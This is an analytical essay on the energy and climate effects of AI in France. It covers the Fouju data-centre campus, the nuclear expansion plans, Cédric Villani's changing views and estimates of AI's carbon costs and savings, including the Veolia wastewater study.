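At the same Paris summit, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, mostly from private and foreign sources and mostly for data centres. That is about 70 times the national AI strategy's €1.5 billion budget for 2022 to 2025. He invited the industry to "plug, baby, plug", a play on Donald Trump's "drill, baby, drill". Lindgaard (2025), writing for the news site Mediapart, asked whether plugging in without limit was any more reasonable than drilling without limit, and noted that the money had so far only been promised.

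The best-known project is at Fouju, a village south-east of Paris. Mistral AI, Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and the Emirati fund MGX plan to build a campus there with a capacity of up to 1.4 gigawatts, more than five times that of the most powerful data centre in France in 2025. At full power all year, it would use about 12 TWh, roughly the annual output of one of the EPR2 nuclear reactors that France plans to build.

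In the summer of 2025 the state electricity company, EDF (2025), announced that 35 new sites could host data centres within two years. The government's bill to simplify economic life contained an article allowing the state to classify data centres as projects of major national interest, which would speed up planning permission and connection to the grid. Villani had wanted to reward data centres for being green, but this article could give them priority for being large and strategic.

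### The case for building in France

The government's environmental argument is that AI will need electricity somewhere, and that French electricity is unusually clean. Nuclear and renewable sources provided 99% of what EDF supplied in France in 2024. Tatot and Vermot Desroches compare the emissions from training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on different national grids. The training took about 1,287 megawatt-hours, from which the carbon intensity of each grid follows:

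| Country | Emissions from training GPT-3 | Implied emissions per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| France | 93 tonnes | 72 grams |
| South Korea | 485 tonnes | 377 grams |
| India | 858 tonnes | 667 grams |

Moving this work from India to France would cut its emissions by almost 90%, but only if the French data centre replaces one elsewhere. If it is an additional data centre, total emissions rise, though by less than if it were built in India. France also exports electricity, and power used by a data centre cannot replace gas or coal in a neighbouring country. The location makes little difference to the metals in the servers or the pollution from making them.

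The other argument is sovereignty, which had also motivated Villani. The École de guerre économique (2026), a Paris school that specialises in economic intelligence, finds a contradiction in this argument because most of the operators, capital and technology come from abroad. Examples include the Emirati money at Fouju and the American chips that such centres need. Having the buildings on French soil gives the state some power over them, but not control of the chips or the models.

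The same school studied the opposition to data centres. The opponents it identified were environmentalists, local politicians who lack the means to assess projects, advocates of sovereignty and groups that reject the whole model. It considers the opponents' environmental arguments sometimes exaggerated but not always wrong, and developers' promises of local jobs and revenue often incomplete.

Hiatus, a coalition of French associations critical of AI, wants a moratorium on large data centres. Its strongest argument is about timing, since these data centres will last for decades and the public has had little chance to discuss what they are for. But a French moratorium, like a national cap on computing, might only move the work abroad.

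The Shift Project (2025) takes a position between these two. When it launched its report on AI and data centres in October 2025, it said France and Europe could either steer the energy use of data centres or endure it. It wants governments and companies to change their technological choices until AI fits within carbon limits. This reverses the usual order of planning, in which companies forecast demand and the state finds the electricity.

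### Who should get the electricity

Whether data centres compete with other users depends on how much electricity France has to spare. In 2023 the grid operator RTE estimated that low-carbon electricity production would have to rise from 395 TWh in 2022 to between 640 and 700 TWh in 2035. The 2022 figure was unusually low because many reactors were out of service. Most of the increase was meant to replace fossil fuels, for example in cars, heating and industry. The Fouju campus alone could take 4% to 5% of the increase. Tatot and Vermot Desroches warned that AI might compete for this electricity with uses essential to the ecological transition.

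So far the new demand has been slow to appear. According to minutes published by the Assemblée nationale, Chaize, the senator behind the 2021 law, told fellow parliamentarians that electricity consumption was stagnating while supply was moving into surplus. He warned that without faster electrification, new power plants might be underused or never recover their costs. This helps the government's case, since a data centre that opens in the next few years could use power that might otherwise go unsold. But Chaize's priority was to electrify what now runs on fossil fuels, and a data centre will still need electricity after the surplus ends.

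In December 2026 Macron said France would build eight large reactors in addition to the six he had announced in 2022, and linked them to AI by calling energy "clearly one of the bottlenecks in the AI race", according to RFI's *France to build eight more nuclear reactors, as Macron eyes AI race* (2026). Nuclear power provided 68% of French electricity in 2025, and Macron argued that it made supply clean and reliable. But hot weather can limit nuclear output when data centres need the most cooling. Three reactors shut down during a heatwave at the end of June 2026, according to RTL's *Six réacteurs à partir de 2038* (2026). Macron was due to confirm the programme on 8 December, with its cost and environmental effects still in dispute, according to Euronews' *Macron to confirm eight new reactors amid nuclear revival debate* (2026).

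Jean-Marc Jancovici of The Shift Project objected before the announcement. He has long supported nuclear power, but he opposed using the new reactors' output for data centres when other essential sectors could have it first. "There is no room to develop AI", he argued in RTL's *Il n'y a pas de place pour développer l'IA* (2026). Putting those sectors first is sound if France still needs to replace large amounts of oil and gas in the 2040s, because each kilowatt-hour would do more for the climate by replacing those fuels than by powering an additional data centre.

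The timetable weakens Macron's argument more than Jancovici's. The first two of the six reactors should start in 2038, and the eight others have no published schedule, so the data centres that investors want to open before 2030 will have to rely on existing plants and new renewables. The first six should cost more than €70 billion. At the same price per reactor, eight more would cost over €93 billion, although RFI reports that EDF hopes to lower the price by repeating the design.

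The next president may also change the plan. All the main candidates for the 2027 election except the hard-left Jean-Luc Mélenchon support new reactors. The right-wing Republicans and the far-right National Rally are reluctant to commit to EDF reactors beyond the first six. The centre-left politician Raphaël Glucksmann wants to know more about costs and construction times before deciding.

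## How Villani's own judgement changed

Villani broke with President Macron's party less than two years after delivering his report, at first over Paris politics rather than ecology. La République en marche expelled him in January 2020 because he would not give up his campaign for mayor in favour of its official candidate. That May he helped found a parliamentary group, Écologie Démocratie Solidarité, and enough deputies left Macron's party to join it that the party lost its absolute majority. The group broke up in October, and when Villani (2021) questioned the government about climate change the following July, the National Assembly listed him as belonging to no group.

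By then he had joined Génération écologie, a small green party led by the former environment minister Delphine Batho. In June 2022 he stood for re-election with NUPES, an alliance of left-wing and green parties, and lost by 19 votes to Paul Midy, from Macron's camp.

### From incentives to limits

In his 2018 report, Villani hoped that AI would improve weather forecasts, but two years later he worried that digital technology would make them worse. In a written question to the research minister, *Conséquences du développement de la 5G sur la recherche en astrophysique* (2020), he warned that 5G networks would use a frequency very close to the one at which scientists observe water in the atmosphere. The interference could weaken short-term forecasts and climate research. He also objected to SpaceX's Starlink satellites, which were bright enough to spoil astronomers' view of the night sky. The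 ministry never answered, and the question lapsed when he lost his seat.

In March 2021 he joined Batho and six other deputies in trying to amend the government's climate bill. *Amendement no 99* (Batho, Julien-Laferrière and colleagues, 2021) proposed a carbon budget for the digital sector, meaning a ceiling on its emissions. The idea came from The Shift Project, which had supplied most of the figures in Villani's report. None of his own proposals in 2018 had included a ceiling of any kind. The amendment had a gap, because French carbon budgets mainly count emissions on French soil, whereas much of the digital footprint comes from factories and data centres abroad.

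Two days later the same deputies proposed suspending the 5G licences that France had granted since November 2020. *Amendement no 2024* (2021) would have kept them suspended until the government assessed the effect on energy use and emissions. The deputies cited the High Council on Climate, an independent advisory body, which expected 5G to add between 2.7 and 6.7 million tonnes to the digital sector's annual footprint by 2030. They also cited the risk to weather forecasts, but that risk concerned frequencies around 26 gigahertz, and the licences were for 3.5 gigahertz.

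In June 2021 Villani co-signed a third amendment, this one to the bill on the digital sector's environmental footprint. *Amendement no 53* (Forteza, Bagarry and colleagues, 2021) would have required public bodies to design their websites and online services to use fewer resources. The rules might have banned autoplaying videos, for example, or required a video's resolution to match the size of the screen. Arcep, the telecoms regulator, could have fined offenders up to 3% of their turnover, or up to €150,000 if they had none. GreenIT, one of the two groups whose tools Villani had recommended in 2018, helped draft the amendment.

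The Assembly rejected all three amendments. They are imperfect evidence of Villani's own views, because other deputies led them and the Assemblée nationale's *Première séance du jeudi 10 juin 2021* (2021) does not list him among the speakers in the general debate on the footprint bill. But he put his name to an emissions ceiling, a moratorium and fines little more than three years after proposing incentives and voluntary disclosure.

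### A "calamitous" impact

Villani gave his fullest verdict on AI and the environment in an interview with Claustres, *L'IA aidera les humains à réparer la planète* ("AI will help humans repair the planet"). It appeared in issue 421 of *CDscope*, the magazine of the Caisse des Dépôts, a French public financial institution. The issue probably dates from January–February 2026, since each issue covers two months and issue 418 was dated July–August 2025 (Caisse des Dépôts, *CDscope*, 2025).

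Asked about AI's ecological impact, Villani called it "calamiteux" (calamitous) and said the harms were far greater than the benefits. He said AI does direct harm through its carbon emissions and its use of energy, raw materials and water. He argued that it also does indirect harm by serving large polluting industries, encouraging people around the world to produce, consume and throw away more, and attracting capital at a time when green investment is being sacrificed. He gave no figures for these claims.

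His list of possible benefits has hardly changed since 2018. It includes saving energy, surveying animal and plant populations, modelling pollution and forecasting the weather. He believes these uses could be very powerful and that plenty of talented people are ready to work on them. He said AI will help repair the planet, provided humans "really want it". The condition matters because the same techniques can help an engineer find a leaking pipe or an oil company find another field, and which use is more common depends on what people are willing to pay for.

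He suggested a form of individual sobriety, in which people ask themselves whether they need a service or whether it wastes their time and makes them dependent. In the same interview he called for a determined European industrial policy, because Europe relies heavily on the United States and Asia for telecommunications and data storage. He did not say how many more data centres this policy would require or what limits they should have. His 2018 report, which promised researchers almost unlimited computing, also left this question open.

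### Productivity, arms races and political courage

In July 2026 Villani discussed AI with a younger mathematician, Loucas Pillaud-Vivien, in Regards' *L'IA rend fou* ("AI drives people mad"). He doubted that AI would raise productivity as much as its promoters promised. He recalled the economist Robert Solow's remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. He said experts still disagree about the reason, and that rebound effects are one possible explanation.

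He also described an arms race, in which everyone has the same tools and so spends more just to keep their place. His example was cybersecurity, where AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Villani was talking about productivity, but the argument also applies to energy. Suppose two rival shops each use 100 kilowatt-hours of AI computing on advertising. One doubles its use to win customers, and the other does the same to win them back. Together they now use 400 kilowatt-hours instead of 200. Each has the customers it started with, whereas in an ordinary rebound people get something in return for the extra consumption.

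Villani saw the same pressure between countries. He said in Off Investigation's *L'IA, champ de bataille entre la Chine et les Etats-Unis* (2026) that Chinese companies had to raise productivity by 30% using AI, while Silicon Valley had adopted 12-hour days, six days a week, to prove that its own revolution was under way. A country in such a race has little reason to limit its computing if the others do not.

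By autumn he seemed to have changed his mind about what politicians lack. He once thought they mainly needed better scientific information but now puts courage first, according to Public Sénat's presentation of its October 2026 television interview, *Cédric Villani, le poète de la mathématique*. The wording is the channel's, but it fits his record. His public calculator of 2018 assumed that people would choose better once they had the figures, while the amendments of 2021 did not rely on that assumption. In the same interview he admitted that scientists had been naive about AI, but *IA : les mathématiciens ont été « naïfs » regrette aujourd'hui Cedric Villani* (Dufeigneux, 2026) links this naivety to the risk that AI will replace mathematicians, not to ecology.

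Villani still thinks information matters. In IRIS's *The central role of the scientist is that of a sentinel* (2026), he said scientists should remind people of orders of magnitude and expose claims that do not add up, while politicians make the decisions. He gave the example of carbon offsetting, where a company may achieve a hundredth or even a thousandth of what it announced. He thought such a company deserved stricter scrutiny if it relied on advanced technology. The same test should apply to AI's climate promises and to the word "calamitous".

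### Carbon costs and possible savings

The electricity used by data centres caused about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency's report *Energy and AI* (2025). That is roughly 0.5% of the world's energy-related emissions, and it includes much computing unrelated to AI. Making the chips and buildings adds more. Even so, today's carbon emissions alone would not justify calling AI's impact calamitous.

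The agency expected the figure to reach 300 million tonnes in 2035, or 500 million if AI grows much faster. It also estimated that existing AI applications could save about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely. In *Green and intelligent* (2025), the economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues estimated larger savings of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035 in electricity, food and cars, while data centres and AI would add 0.4 to 1.6 billion.

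Dividing the added emissions by the potential savings gives the share of the savings that people would have to achieve for AI to break even:

| Estimate for 2035 | Emissions caused (million tonnes) | Potential savings (million tonnes) | Share needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, expected growth | 300 | 1,400 | 21% |
| IEA, fast growth | 500 | 1,400 | 36% |
| Stern, most favourable | 400 | 5,400 | 7% |
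| Stern, least favourable | 1,600 | 3,200 | 50% |

All four rows suggest that the benefits could exceed the harm, contrary to Villani's verdict. But the harm is more likely to occur than the benefits. Companies are already building the data centres, and each one will emit carbon from the day it opens unless its electricity is clean. The savings require thousands of decisions by factories, farms, drivers and governments. The IEA itself warned that nothing at present guarantees wide adoption and that the total effect could be marginal. Stern's larger figures also depend on people switching faster to electric cars and alternatives to meat, and AI can only help persuade them.

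Rebound effects could reduce the savings further. If AI makes driving cheaper and easier, for instance, some people will drive instead of taking the train. Carbon savings elsewhere also do not replace the scarce local water that a data centre uses.

### What AI has saved so far

Philippe Aghion, who won the Nobel Prize in Economics in 2025, is among those who think the debate overlooks AI's benefits. In *AI and Climate Change*, published in May 2026, Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues argue that critics too often judge AI in general by the energy needed to train the largest language models. Their study looks at wastewater plants run by the French company Veolia, which use a much smaller AI system.

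The bacteria that break down pollutants in these plants need oxygen. The blowers that supply the air use about half of a plant's electricity. Conventional controls tend to supply too much air, because operators want to stay safely within the legal limits for water quality. A system from the start-up PureControl collects data about every 15 minutes on water flow, chemistry, weather and electricity prices. It keeps a virtual copy of the plant up to date, predicts how much pollution will arrive, and decides when and how hard to run the blowers. Operators can still take over.

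About 15 plants used nearly 10% less electricity on days when the AI was fully in control than on days when it was off. The AI's own consumption was less than 1% of the saving. In the rare cases where a plant needed new equipment, the emissions from that equipment cancelled out at most 30% to 45% of the benefit.

These results are preliminary, and Veolia and PureControl were partners in the study. Operators may also be more likely to switch the AI off on difficult days, such as during storms, when the plant would use more electricity anyway. The researchers are therefore comparing the periods just before and after unplanned interruptions in which the AI stopped for reasons unrelated to the plant's workload.

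One plant in the study used 1,108 kilowatt-hours in a day. By a rough calculation, saving 10% of that every day comes to about 40 megawatt-hours a year. If all of the roughly 200 Veolia plants with the system were the same size, they would save about 8 gigawatt-hours a year. The planned data-centre campus at Fouju could use 1,500 times as much, or 150 times as much if the average plant were ten times larger. Wastewater is only one industry, and the global estimates add up many such applications, but it would take a very large number of them to reach those totals.

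The study also weakens the case for weighing the costs and benefits of all AI together. Data centres are using more electricity largely because of generative AI, while many of the proven savings come from small, specialised models that need little computing. Most of the benefits Villani lists come from such models, and a country could have PureControl's savings without building a campus like Fouju. His verdict is therefore more convincing as a criticism of where the money and electricity are going than as a judgement on AI as a whole.

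### The indirect harms

Villani's case depends heavily on indirect harms, which are much harder to measure than direct ones. Gangloff (2026), in *Impacts environnementaux du numérique, focus sur l'IA*, separates the direct impacts of making, using and discarding equipment from efficiency gains, substitution and rebound effects. Most of the indirect harms Villani cites belong to a broader category, changes to the whole economy. To measure them, researchers would have to know what companies and consumers would have done without AI.

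AI's service to polluting industries is the easiest to illustrate. In 2019 ExxonMobil announced that Microsoft's cloud technology, including machine learning, could help it produce up to 50,000 more barrels of oil equivalent a day by 2025 in the Permian Basin, in the southern United States. If all of it were crude oil, burning it would emit nearly 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or about 4% of the emissions caused by all the world's data centres in 2024. This was one contract at one company, so the total harm could be large. The example doesn't establish how large it has been, because the figure was a forecast, machine learning was only part of the package, and some of the oil would have replaced oil from elsewhere.

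Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimated in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tonnes of electronic waste from 2020 to 2030. The world threw away about 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone. AI's share is therefore small, although servers contain valuable metals worth recovering.

The claim about green investment is weaker, at least worldwide. The IEA expected investment in clean energy to reach about $2.2 trillion in 2025, twice as much as in fossil fuels. AI may still have drawn money away from clean energy, but this is difficult to prove or disprove. The Veblen Institute's *Vertiges de l'IA* complains that huge sums have gone into AI without anyone asking what society gains, but this is an opinion, not a measurement. Competition for electricity is easier to observe, as in the French dispute,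 covered by RTL in December 2026, over whether new reactors should supply data centres.

AI's effect on consumerism is the hardest to assess, since nobody can observe what shoppers would have bought without its recommendations and targeted advertising. Abitbol and colleagues write that no one has seriously tried to calculate how much energy AI uses or saves overall. If they are right, Villani's claim that the harms are far greater is a plausible judgement about where the industry is heading, but no one yet has the figures to confirm it.

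### Mistral and sobriety

Villani made one exception to his criticism of the industry, praising the designers at the French company Mistral AI as far more aware of the importance of using resources sparingly than the American technology bosses.

He has a good case on transparency. In July 2025 Mistral published a life-cycle study of its model Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME. Training the model and running it for 18 months caused 20,400 tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water. A reply of about a page caused 1.14 grams of emissions and consumed 45 millilitres of water. Google published figures for its Gemini models a month later, but left out training. Mistral also told customers that a model ten times larger has roughly ten times the impact for the same amount of text, and advised them to choose a model that suited the task.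 Villani had wanted this kind of information for his public calculator.

Sobriety, however, means reducing demand. Mistral may well produce each answer more cleanly than its rivals, especially on French electricity, but its business depends on increasing demand. The company is a partner in the planned Fouju campus and also sells computing power directly. In May 2026 Caisse des Dépôts (2026), whose magazine had published Villani's praise, announced an agreement with Mistral for generative AI tools and access to graphics processors.
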